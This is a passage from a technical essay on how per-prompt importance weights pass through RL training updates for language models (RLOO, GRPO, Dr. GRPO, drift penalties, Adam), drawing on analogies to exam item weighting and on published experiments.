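An examiner could hardly print negative marks beside a question. Measurement weights and importance weights have different purposes, as in the earlier case of the fatal drug interaction, and only measurement weights can be estimated from test answers. An easy but vital item may therefore deserve four points, even if that makes the total a less accurate measure of ability.

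In real exams, the marks a question carries don't closely match how well it measures. *Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection* (Benton, 2018) analyzed 15,892 questions from 515 exams. The average correlation between a question and the rest of its exam was 0.38 for 1-mark questions and 0.59 for questions worth 5 to 9 marks. Six separate 1-mark questions would together have a correlation of about 0.71. Benton estimates that a typical 6-mark question measures only as well as three 1-mark questions, so by this standard examiners give long questions about twice the marks they deserve.

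Benton doesn't recommend cutting those marks. He also looked for the weights that best predicted each candidate's results in other exams. On average, these weights made 1-mark questions worth about 30% more and questions worth 10 or more marks worth about 30% less. But rescoring the exams this way increased the median correlation with other results only from 0.777 to 0.778, and a chemistry exam isn't meant to predict results in other subjects.

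His data also show that no single weight is best even for statistical purposes. A question's correlation with the rest of its exam was almost unrelated to its best weight for prediction. A high correlation can mean that a question measures the subject well or that the other questions already cover the same ground. The two-parameter model rules out this overlap by assuming that only ability connects one answer with another.

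Anyone who needs both kinds of weight can keep them separate by measuring first and weighting afterwards. John Michael Linacre, who wrote the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, recommends this order in the program's *Weighting items and persons* for tests where some items are critical to competence. The analyst first fits the model without weights and looks for items that don't fit, then adds the weights and checks which estimated difficulties have changed.

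The reason for this order is that the Rasch model treats each answer as one independent piece of evidence, and a weight of 2 makes the program count the same answer twice. Doubling every weight on a test with a reliability of 0.80 would raise the reported reliability to 0.89 without a single new answer. Linacre takes the true reliability from the unweighted analysis, Rᵤ. If the weighted analysis gives R_w, he multiplies all the weights by

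Rᵤ(1 − R_w) / [(1 − Rᵤ)R_w],

which is 0.5 in this example and undoes the doubling. For a 20-item test with a weight of 2.5 on one item, Winsteps' *IWEIGHT= item (variable) weighting* suggests using 2.33 for that item and 0.93 for the others, so that the weights still add up to 20.

Widening an item's score range is a riskier way to give it more weight. *How to Assign Item Weights* (Linacre and Wright, 1995) describes an essay marked from 0 to 10. If the examiner changes the scale to 0 to 100, the essay's estimated difficulty ends up about a tenth as far from the average ability as before. A hard essay then looks only slightly harder than average, even though the question and the students' answers haven't changed.

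## What happens to a prompt's weight inside the training update

An examiner who changes the points for an item can see the effect by rescoring the answers. The effect of a prompt's weight is harder to see because the training algorithm subtracts a baseline from the weighted reward and may divide the result by a standard deviation, and then an optimizer rescales the gradient. Some of these steps preserve the weight and others remove it.

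### From reward to gradient

Let s be the weight on a prompt, so that a right answer gets a reward of s and a wrong one gets 0. Let p be the model's pass rate on that prompt, and let z = log[p / (1 − p)] be the log-odds of success, or success logit. As z increases, the log-probability of a right answer rises at the rate 1 − p and the log-probability of a wrong answer falls at the rate p.

In a large group, RLOO's baseline is close to sp. A right answer therefore has an advantage of s(1 − p), and a wrong one has an advantage of −sp. Multiplying each advantage by its gradient and averaging over right and wrong answers gives

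p × s(1 − p) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−sp) × (−p) = s p(1 − p).

In the update to a prompt's own success logit, the prompt's weight is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of passing the prompt. The same expression gives the variance of a right-or-wrong test item, with p as the proportion of people who pass it. A prompt that the model nearly always passes therefore has little effect on its own logit, just as an item that nearly everyone passes has little effective weight.

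A real model has billions of parameters instead of one logit per prompt, but the same coefficients apply. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, the update is a coefficient times the difference between the average gradient of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. The coefficient depends only on the algorithm and on how many answers were right. The size of the difference varies from prompt to prompt, so two prompts with the same coefficient may change the model by different amounts.

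### How GRPO cancels the weight

GRPO divides the centered reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying every reward in the group by s multiplies both by s, so the weight cancels:

[s × correct(y) − sp] / [s√(p(1 − p))] = [correct(y) − p] / √(p(1 − p)).

The pull becomes √(p(1 − p)), whatever the weight. Multiplying one prompt's reward by a thousand produces practically the same update. The weight does not cancel exactly because programmers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001 and a pass rate of 95%, doubling the reward increases the advantages by about 0.02%.

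*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a case where this cancellation could do harm. A language model recommended lists of items, and the reward depended on the proportion of people who named the same items. A match with one person out of 40 should have counted far less than a match with all 40. But if only one list in a group matched anything, GRPO gave it the same advantage in both cases. In one run, the measure of the model's drift from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers added a control on length, so they regard the amplification as a worst case.

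REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the ratios between prompts' weights. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar batch-wide scale in its own algorithm because a separate scale for each group would cancel its per-prompt weights. The division removes only a factor shared by the whole batch, so weights of 10 and 20 have the same effect as weights of 1 and 2. The weights therefore affect the update only when a batch mixes prompts of different importance. If one batch held only prompts with weight 2 and the next only prompts with weight 1, the division would remove the weights, just as GRPO does.

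The version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the batch mean has another drawback. Suppose half of a batch comes from a prompt with a weight of 2 and a pass rate of 95%, and half from a prompt with a weight of 1 and a pass rate of 50%. The average reward is 1.2, so even a right answer to the second prompt gets a negative advantage. Wrong answers to that prompt get a much more negative advantage, so the update still favors right answers on average, but it is noisier. Subtracting the group mean first avoids this.

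### Two prompts compared

Suppose prompt A has a weight of 2 and a pass rate of 95%, and prompt B has a weight of 1 and a pass rate of 50%. The last two columns of the table show A's pull relative to B's at other pass rates for A. For REINFORCE++, the batch contains equal numbers of responses to A and B.

| Algorithm | Pull of A | Pull of B | A relative to B | If A's pass rate were 50% | If A's pass rate were 99% |
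| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO | 0.095 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| REINFORCE++, group mean first | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Prompt A, the more important one, has less pull than B in every row. Under RLOO, doubling A's reward raises its pull only from 19% of B's to 38%. Under GRPO with very large groups, the weight has no effect, yet A's share is slightly larger than under RLOO with the doubled reward, because taking the square root of p(1 − p) narrows the gap between easy and moderately hard prompts.

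That advantage disappears at realistic group sizes. With eight responses per group, all eight are right in 66% of A's groups. Every response's advantage is then zero, so the prompt's weight has no effect. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. They calculate that groups of eight give GRPO only 54% of its large-group pull at a pass rate of 5% or 95%, compared with 93% at a pass rate of 50%. Reaching 95% of the large-group pull takes 69 responses at the two extreme pass rates and 11 at 50%. A silent group also contributes nothing under RLOO, but RLOO's average pull is s p(1 − p) for groups of any size.

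The ratio of A's pull to B's changes during training. If B's pass rate stays at 50%, A pulls harder than B under RLOO only while A's pass rate is between about 15% and 85%. If training raises A from 95% to 99% and B from 50% to 80%, the ratio falls from 0.38 to 0.12. Keeping A's pull at twice that of a prompt with a 50% pass rate would require a weight of 10.5 when A reaches 95% and 50.5 when it reaches 99%.

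Whether this decline is a fault depends on the designer's aim. If the designer wants the highest weighted total, s is the value of each additional percentage point, and a prompt with a 99% pass rate has only one point left to gain. RLOO follows the gradient of exactly that total. If the designer considers one failure in a hundred unacceptable on a medical emergency, the prompt's influence on the update declines too early.

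### The dispute over difficulty bias

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticized GRPO's division for giving too much weight to very easy and very hard questions, which it calls a question-level difficulty bias. The bias is relative to the gradient of the average pass rate, which RLOO follows. GRPO multiplies a prompt's part of that gradient by 1 / √(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Extreme prompts still pull less than moderate ones under GRPO, as the easy prompt and B show in the table, but by a smaller margin than under RLOO.

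The paper's remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that this makes Dr. GRPO's advantages equal to RLOO's apart from a constant factor. Dr. GRPO therefore preserves importance weights too, although its designers removed the division for a different reason.

*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias, because the factor p(1 − p) remains. By its standard, which differs from the Dr. GRPO paper's, an unbiased method would weight every question equally, whatever its pass rate. But the factor is a bias only if the goal is something other than maximizing the average pass rate. Any method that maximizes that average must include p(1 − p), because it is the derivative of a pass rate with respect to its logit.

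According to Bay and Yearick, with very large groups and equal weights, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of p, and GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. Adding importance weights changes the first objective to the average of s × p but does not change the second. In the earlier exam example, one habit gave pass rates of 60% on 10-point questions and 90% on 2-point questions, and another gave 70% and 60%. With rewards of 10 and 2, Dr. GRPO's objective is higher for the second habit. GRPO's objective is higher for the first, by 4.27 to 3.75 per pair of questions, and would be for any pair of positive rewards.

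To estimate how much the division matters in practice, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates from 64 attempts by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total pull under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The division therefore moves much less of the pull at the group sizes people use. Silent groups are a bigger obstacle because, on these problems, 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

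The simulation also followed 6,000 artificial prompts for 150 training steps. The average pass rate on the hardest quarter rose to 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may come from the size of the steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which never exceeds 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards, so the division at least doubles every update. Each artificial prompt had its own parameter, so learning one could not interfere with another.

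### Reasons to keep the division

Dropping the division by the standard deviation preserves the weights but may make training worse. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the division gives each prompt a suitable step size. An algorithm that climbs a curve can safely take long steps where the slope changes slowly but needs short ones where it changes quickly. In the paper's simplified model, the slope can change fastest for prompts with pass rates near 50%, where the reward's standard deviation is also largest. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shortens the steps where long ones would be risky.

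They prove that this gives GRPO a better guaranteed rate of convergence if the average standard deviation stays below 0.4. The proof assumes that each question has one correct response, that the algorithm knows the exact gradients, and that the gradients of different questions are at right angles. In the experiments, the gradients were nearly at right angles at first but became more aligned during training.

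The table shows accuracy after training on mathematics questions, with three runs per method. The methods all subtracted the group mean and differed only in the divisor. The first three rows come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the last from one with 7 billion.

| Questions | Group standard deviation | Batch standard deviation | No division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, easier | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
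| GSM8K, harder | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| MATH, levels 1–5 | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

The smaller model did 2 to 4 percentage points worse without the division. Removing it made no clear difference for the larger model, which could solve 68% of the questions before training. Most of the larger model's groups were silent, and the remaining prompts had similar pass rates, so the division had little effect. With groups of eight, the division changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of about 1.5. In a single run on harder questions, the larger model did better with the division.

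When rewards are noisy, the division can make the trained model worse. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on general requests, using scores from a reward model. Differences in score between about equally good responses are then mostly noise, which the division magnifies. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing prompts of a second test, ArenaHard. It had little effect on mathematics, where the rewards were exact. The effect of preserving importance weights in this way therefore depends on the task, and it may improve performance on open-ended writing.

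### Weights that favor hard prompts

Researchers have also replaced GRPO's factor on purpose. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) multiply the centered reward by a function of the group's pass rate, p. One version uses 1/p, which changes a prompt's weight in the update from p(1 − p) to 1 − p, so harder prompts count more. It also updates the model on groups with no right answers, by making all the sampled responses less likely.

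The first test used a model with 3 billion parameters that had to combine given numbers into an equation with a given result. Its accuracy rose from about 2.5% to about 80% with weights that favored hard prompts, and to 74% with GRPO and RLOO. The methods performed similarly for the first 150 to 200 steps and diverged afterwards, when many hard prompts still remained. On school mathematics, a model that started at 1.3% also did slightly better with one of the new weightings than with GRPO. Two other models, which started at roughly 30% to 40%, showed no meaningful difference.

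These results show that the balance between prompts can affect what a model learns, but the new weights would reduce the relative pull of an easy, important prompt. If the pull were s(1 − p), A's would be 0.10 and B's 0.50, a ratio of 0.2 compared with 0.38 under RLOO.

Heckel and colleagues also tried dividing by p(1 − p), which gives every mixed group the same pull. Accuracy was about the same as under GRPO. Multiplying by s as well would make the pull equal to the importance weight, much as an examiner can solve for the nominal weights that produce the intended effective ones. But silent groups would still reduce A's average pull, which with eight responses would be 0.67, compared with 0.99 for B. When seven of A's eight responses were right, the wrong one would have an advantage of −16, so one mistake by the model or the scorer could change the model a lot.

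### The optimizer and the drift penalty

After the algorithm has calculated the gradient, an optimizer decides how far to move each parameter. Adam, a very common choice, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. It moves the parameter by

learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient).

Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's step by 10, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of a small constant in the denominator. A designer who multiplies all rewards by 10 under RLOO should therefore see almost no change. Weights that differ between prompts still have an effect, as long as the prompts affect the same parameters. If only important prompts moved a particular parameter, their weight would be a common factor in that parameter's gradients, and Adam would cancel it.

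Ge and colleagues point out that Adam does not fully absorb a factor that changes during training, because its averages need time to adjust. With the settings in their experiments, if a steady gradient suddenly became ten times larger, the step would grow about fivefold within 20 updates and still be about three times its original size after 100. Raising the weights halfway through training therefore also temporarily raises the learning rate.

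Gradient clipping is another exception. Many training programs shrink any gradient whose overall length exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and two batches have gradients of length 0.5 and 2. Clipping reduces the second to 1, so it counts twice as much as the first. Multiplying all rewards by four makes the lengths 2 and 8, so clipping reduces both to 1 and the batches count equally. Adam cannot restore the original balance because it receives the gradients after clipping.

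A common factor also matters if the training objective includes a separate penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before training. Larger rewards then strengthen one part of the gradient and leave the other as it was. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. For a right-or-wrong reward with weight s, it implies

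log-odds of success after training = log-odds in the reference model + s/β,

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a prompt that starts at 50% would end at 88% with a weight of 1 and at 98% with a weight of 2. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

GRPO removes a prompt's weight, s, when it standardizes the rewards. If it then adds a separate penalty for drift, the weight cannot change the balance between correctness and drift. If the designer instead subtracts the penalty from each response's reward before standardization, the weight does not cancel completely, and a larger s makes correctness count for more of the difference between responses and drift for less.

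The penalty matters most for prompts with pass rates near 0% or 100%. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six equal groups by the variance of their rewards and measured each group's gradients. The task's contribution to the gradient grew with the variance, while the contribution from the drift penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed about the same. Low-variance prompts therefore mostly trained the model to satisfy the penalty and the bonus. Training only on the prompts with the most variance improved performance, but this filter would often discard a prompt like A, however important it was.

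### Where to apply the weight

Under GRPO, a designer can preserve a weight by applying it after the division:

Aᵢ = s × (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With very large groups, A's pull would then be 0.44 and B's 0.50. Lin and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that weighting the advantage can change what a model learns. Their models answered the same question about several versions of a photo that differed in one small object. For example, a woman might be holding a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. The algorithm gave more weight to a version when the model tended to answer the other versions correctly, because one more right answer would then make the whole set correct.

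The trained model answered every version correctly in 63.3% of sets, compared with 58.7% without the extra weight and 59.3% with standard GRPO. The gain over unweighted training disappeared when the researchers took the weights from photos with unrelated questions, which is similar to shuffling importance weights among questions. The gain therefore depended on which prompts received the weight.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, also multiply advantages after calculating them. Their factor strengthens right answers and weakens wrong ones on prompts that are hard for the current model, and does the reverse on easy prompts. Across five mathematics tests, the factor raised GRPO's average accuracy from 46.5% to 48.7% for one model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for a larger one. These results are weaker evidence about a per-prompt weight, because right and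 wrong answers to the same prompt get different factors.

The bias in Yang and colleagues' title is also narrower than the title suggests. If a model passes a prompt 5% of the time, a group of eight that contains a right answer has a measured pass rate of at least 12.5%. This inflated baseline makes the right answer look less exceptional than it is. But they acknowledge that the error averages out to zero once silent groups are included.

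The other main way to apply a weight is to change how often each prompt is sampled. If the trainer draws A twice as often as B, A contributes twice as many updates, and division within a group can't cancel that. The developers of the language model Kimi K1.5 favored hard prompts by drawing each one in proportion to its failure rate. Ge and colleagues drew prompts in proportion to a running estimate of each prompt's standard deviation and kept GRPO's usual update. Since GRPO's pull is also proportional to the standard deviation, the two factors multiply to p(1 − p), the same as under RLOO. For the larger model in the earlier table, this raised accuracy to 87.1%, about one point above training without division. A designer could include importance by drawing prompts in proportion to s times the standard deviation, which would make the average pull under GRPO proportional to s p(1 − p).

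Sampling more responses takes more computation than multiplying the advantage, but it adds less noise, just as adding a second question to a test adds less error than doubling the points for the first. It also makes a prompt less likely to provide no training signal. For A, that chance is 66% with one group of eight responses and 44% with two.

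## When a prompt's weight can change what the model learns

A weight that survives every step of the training update may still leave the final model unchanged. With per-prompt weights, training tries to maximize

J = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ,

where sᵢ is the weight of prompt i and pᵢ is the model's pass rate on it. Suppose the model can improve on each prompt without getting worse on any other. J is then highest when every pass rate is as high as possible, whether the weights are equal or one prompt counts a thousand times as much as another. Every set of positive weights therefore has the same best policy, a policy being the probabilities that a model gives to its possible responses.

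*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) makes almost the same argument about the choice of algorithm. REINFORCE, GRPO and similar algorithms in effect maximize different increasing functions of the pass rate. Davis and Recht call the choice of function "superfluous" if the model is flexible enough and training finds the global maximum, because the best policy for any of these functions puts all the probability on correct answers. A pass rate multiplied by a positive weight is also an increasing function of the pass rate, so the argument covers importance weights too.

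Weights can still affect the speed of learning. In an idealized model that Heckel and colleagues analyze, a prompt's pass rate p rises at a rate proportional to s p(1 − p), so its log-odds rise at a constant rate proportional to s. The table follows two prompts that start at 50%. One unit of time is how long the prompt with weight 1 takes to gain 1 in log-odds.

| Training time | Pass rate, weight 1 | Pass rate, weight 2 | Gap in percentage points |
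| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 10.9 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.03 |

The prompt with weight 2 reaches any given pass rate in half the time, but its lead eventually disappears.

### Conflict between prompts

The argument fails if the model can't do its best on every prompt at once. Suppose a model has a single setting, u, between 0 and 1, and its pass rate is u on prompt A and 1 − u on prompt B. Any change that helps A hurts B by exactly as much. The weighted total is

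s_A u + s_B(1 − u) = s_B + (s_A − s_B)u.

If A has the larger weight, the total rises steadily with u and is highest at u = 1, where the model always passes A and never passes B. The best policy depends only on which weight is larger, so this is true whether A's weight is 1% larger than B's or a hundred times larger. A designer who doubles A's weight to shift the balance a little could therefore end up with a model that never passes B.

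The ratio matters when the prompts trade off at some other rate. In the earlier exam example, gaining one percentage point on the 10-point questions meant losing three on the 2-point questions, so the ratio of the rewards had to be above three to one. The rate may also get worse as the model specializes. For instance, if the best attainable pass rates satisfy p_A² + p_B² = 1, the weighted total is highest where p_A / p_B = s_A / s_B. Equal weights give 71% on both prompts, weights of 2 and 1 give 89% and 45%, and weights of 5 and 1 give 98% and 20%. Pass rates shift gradually with the weights, as the designer probably intends, only when the tradeoff is curved like this one.

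Training on one task often hurts performance on another. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), a model trained on mathematics and then on general chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. The opposite order lowered the mathematics score by 1.3 points. *ReSI-Math* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on single problems in sequence, returning to an earlier problem lowered its average on the full test from 80.16 to 78.47.

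However, such losses don't prove that one model could not do well on both tasks. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to predict text, using seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. All the models in the table saw the same 30 billion tokens. The weights multiplied each subject's prediction loss, and the training was not reinforcement learning.

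| Training | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.78 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, equal weights | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Mixed, double weight on mathematics | 32.27 | 38.59 |

The model in the last row did better on both tests than either model in the first two rows. Much of the apparent conflict between the subjects therefore came from the order of training rather than from a limit on what a model of this size can learn. The 0.87-point gain over equal weights on general knowledge may be due to chance, but the 10.92-point gain on mathematics is too large for that. Even larger weights raised the mathematics score further but eventually lowered the knowledge score, which suggests a real tradeoff at more extreme weights.

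### Limited training and limited capacity

Training runs usually end long before every pass rate reaches its maximum. If training in the earlier example stopped after one unit of time, the 15-point gap between the two prompts would remain.

Weights that change during training can have large effects in a run of ordinary length. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to reasoning tasks on which the model did badly or had stopped improving. Accuracy on the worst task ended 16 to 28 percentage points higher than under standard GRPO, while average accuracy stayed competitive. With three tasks, the method needed half as many steps to reach 50% accuracy on the worst one.

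This gain came from both the weights and a change in sampling. Tasks differ in how many of their groups are silent, and a weak task with many silent groups gets less influence than its weight implies. Ramesh and colleagues corrected for this by changing how they filled each batch. They also based the weights on the model's performance, not on the importance of the tasks. When the weights depended on reward alone, nearly all the weight went to whichever task the model was doing worst on at the time, and the model almost stopped training on an arithmetic puzzle.

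Tasks with equal weights can also have very different influence on training. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled several tasks equally often under GRPO and measured their gradients. The squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times larger for programming than for a set of mathematics problems, and up to 33 times larger for basic arithmetic than for harder mathematics. When the squared length is 33 times larger, the length is about 5.7 times larger, so the harder problems would still have a much smaller gradient if their weight were doubled.

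The larger gradients did not produce more learning either. Gains in programming were among the smallest, as were gains in arithmetic in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. A designer who wants to control the balance between tasks in a short run therefore has to measure the gradients as well as choose the weights.

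An early lead may also last longer in reinforcement learning than the idealized model implies, because a language model learns from its own responses. Success on some prompts can then make success on others rarer. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that learning to solve some problems lowered the model's confidence in correct solutions to others. *POPE* (2026) found that adding unrelated easy problems stalled the model's progress on the hard ones, while it improved on the easy ones.

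The number of responses per prompt seems to matter here. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) compared groups of 8 and 128 responses on easy problems, using the same amount of computation. Pass rates split into a cluster near 100% and a persistent remainder near 0% with groups of 8, but stayed more evenly spread with groups of 128. If a weight determines which prompts improve first, it might also determine which ones reach the cluster near 100%, even if a better training run could have solved them all. None of these experiments varied importance weights, so this is a conjecture.

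A larger reward can't help on a prompt the model never gets right, because there is no correct response to reward. Heckel and colleagues partly avoid this limit by updating the model on groups with no right answers. Without those updates, their results were worse but still better than GRPO's. Some of the benefit therefore came from updates that no positive weight on correct answers could produce.

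### A lasting effect from the drift penalty

If the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, weights can change the best policy even when the prompts don't conflict. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of this objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

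Take one prompt with weight s, and let q be the reference model's pass rate and p the new one. The cheapest way to raise the pass rate is to scale up the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and scale down the probabilities of all wrong ones by another. The objective for this prompt is then

s p − β[p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))].

The reward grows at the constant rate s as p rises, while the penalty grows faster and faster. The maximum is where the two rates are equal:

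s = β[log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))].

Rearranging this gives Matrenok and colleagues' formula in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] × exp(s / β).

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a general formula for rewards with two possible values, and this formula leads to the same result when failure earns 0 and success earns s. The exponential form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory.

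With β = 0.5, a weight of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a weight of 2 multiplies them by 54.6.

| Reference pass rate | Best pass rate, weight 1 | Best pass rate, weight 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 65% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

These differences would remain no matter how long training lasted. They are also useful when a prompt is easy but important. If the reference model already handles a medical emergency correctly 95% of the time, doubling the weight reduces the failure rate after training from about one in 140 to one in 1,000.

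The effect of a weight depends on how it is applied. Doubling the reward on a prompt doubles s and leaves β unchanged. Sampling the prompt twice as often doubles its share of both the reward and the penalty, so s/β and the best pass rate stay the same. Under GRPO with a separate penalty, doubling the reward doesn't change the best pass rate either, because standardization cancels the weight. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the corresponding formula for GRPO, in which 1/√(p(1 − p)) replaces s, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero.

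These formulas assume that the model can represent any policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real models can't, and that a weak drift penalty then pushes them toward repeating a few valid responses, which is an easy way to be right almost every time. A larger weight on a prompt acts like a weaker penalty on that prompt, so it might make the model's answers to important prompts less varied as well as more reliable. Some training runs, including one of Heckel and colleagues' mathematics experiments, have no drift penalty, so a weight cannot have a lasting effect by effectively weakening it.

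### Fading weights in supervised learning

Researchers first noticed in supervised learning (where a network learns from examples with known answers) that weights can stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photos of each. They varied the relative weight of the classes from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many test photos a network labeled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data.

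The networks also came to agree on individual photos. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test photo the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting points. This comparison slightly favors the weighted models, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine runs for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, a 256-fold weight seems to have affected the labels no more than the random starting point did.

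The explanation involves the networks' margins, which measure how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes. With the usual loss functions, an example with a large margin m contributes about exp(−m) to the loss. Giving it a weight of w changes this to

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)),

which is the same as reducing its margin by log w. For a weight of 256, that is only 5.5. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its margins, and a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less.

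Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that a linear model trained on perfectly separable classes approaches the same boundary whatever the weights, but slowly. Their bound on the remaining difference is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. If no boundary can separate the classes, which is the supervised version of a conflict between prompts, the weights help determine the final solution.

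The main exceptions in reinforcement learning have counterparts in these experiments. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. Like a drift penalty, it stops the model from reaching the extreme solutions at which the weights no longer matter. Model capacity also matters, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which weights had less effect on larger models than on smaller ones.

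*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows how weights change the order of learning. They trained a network to recognize four handwritten digits, using 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights don't change the final solution, but the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its weight.

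For language models, training may end before the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers typically train it on such a task for three or four passes through the data, but the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. In the longest run by Li and colleagues, which used 240 billion tokens and included programming code, automatically chosen weights still improved the score on school mathematics by 17.06 points. A model of that size can't predict every next word of so much text, so it never reaches the point where the weights stop mattering.

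### What the testing research predicts

The research on unit weights is about ranking people by total score. It applies directly to value-weighted accuracy, which is the points a model earns for correct answers divided by the points available. If models that do well on some questions tend to do well on the others, weighted and plain accuracy will rank them almost identically on a long test, for the same reason that changing the weights on a human exam has little effect on how people rank.

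A training update adds up the gradients from different prompts, and the result depends on whether a change to the model that helps with one prompt helps or hurts with another. An exam total combines the scores of people who have already learned, and its robustness depends on how those scores correlate. The training update contains no such correlation between prompts, so the robustness of exam totals doesn't predict what a model will learn from weighted prompts.

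Either kind of insensitivity to weights can therefore occur without the other. Doubling the weight of one of two unrelated questions noticeably changes the ranking, but it does not change the best policy for a model that can learn to answer both. Tripling half the weights on the earlier 50-item test barely affects the ranking, but using those weights in a short training run could greatly change which questions the model learns first.

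Training can also weaken the correlations that the ranking result depends on. Models trained without weights may differ mainly in general ability, so their scores on 10-point and 2-point questions rise and fall together. Models trained with different weights may differ more in which questions they do best on. Their scores on the two kinds of question could then be negatively correlated, and the weights used to rank them would matter much more.

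Such a shift may not change plain accuracy. Suppose an exam has equal numbers of 10-point and 2-point questions, and weighted training raises the pass rate on the 10-point questions by 3 percentage points and lowers it on the 2-point questions by 3. Plain accuracy stays the same, while value-weighted accuracy rises by (10 × 3 − 2 × 3) / 12, or 2 percentage points. A researcher would have to report the two pass rates separately to distinguish this shift from an improvement of 2 percentage points on every question.

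## The main experiment: rewards scaled by exam points

Yu and colleagues report accuracy separately for high-value and low-value questions, so their experiment is useful for judging whether per-prompt weights work. They trained six pairs of models on exam questions. One model in each pair earned the same reward for every correct answer, and the other earned more for questions worth more points. In all six pairs, the weighted model had higher value-weighted accuracy and gave shorter answers. They conclude that the real point values caused these changes, but several of their runs are hard to reconcile with this.

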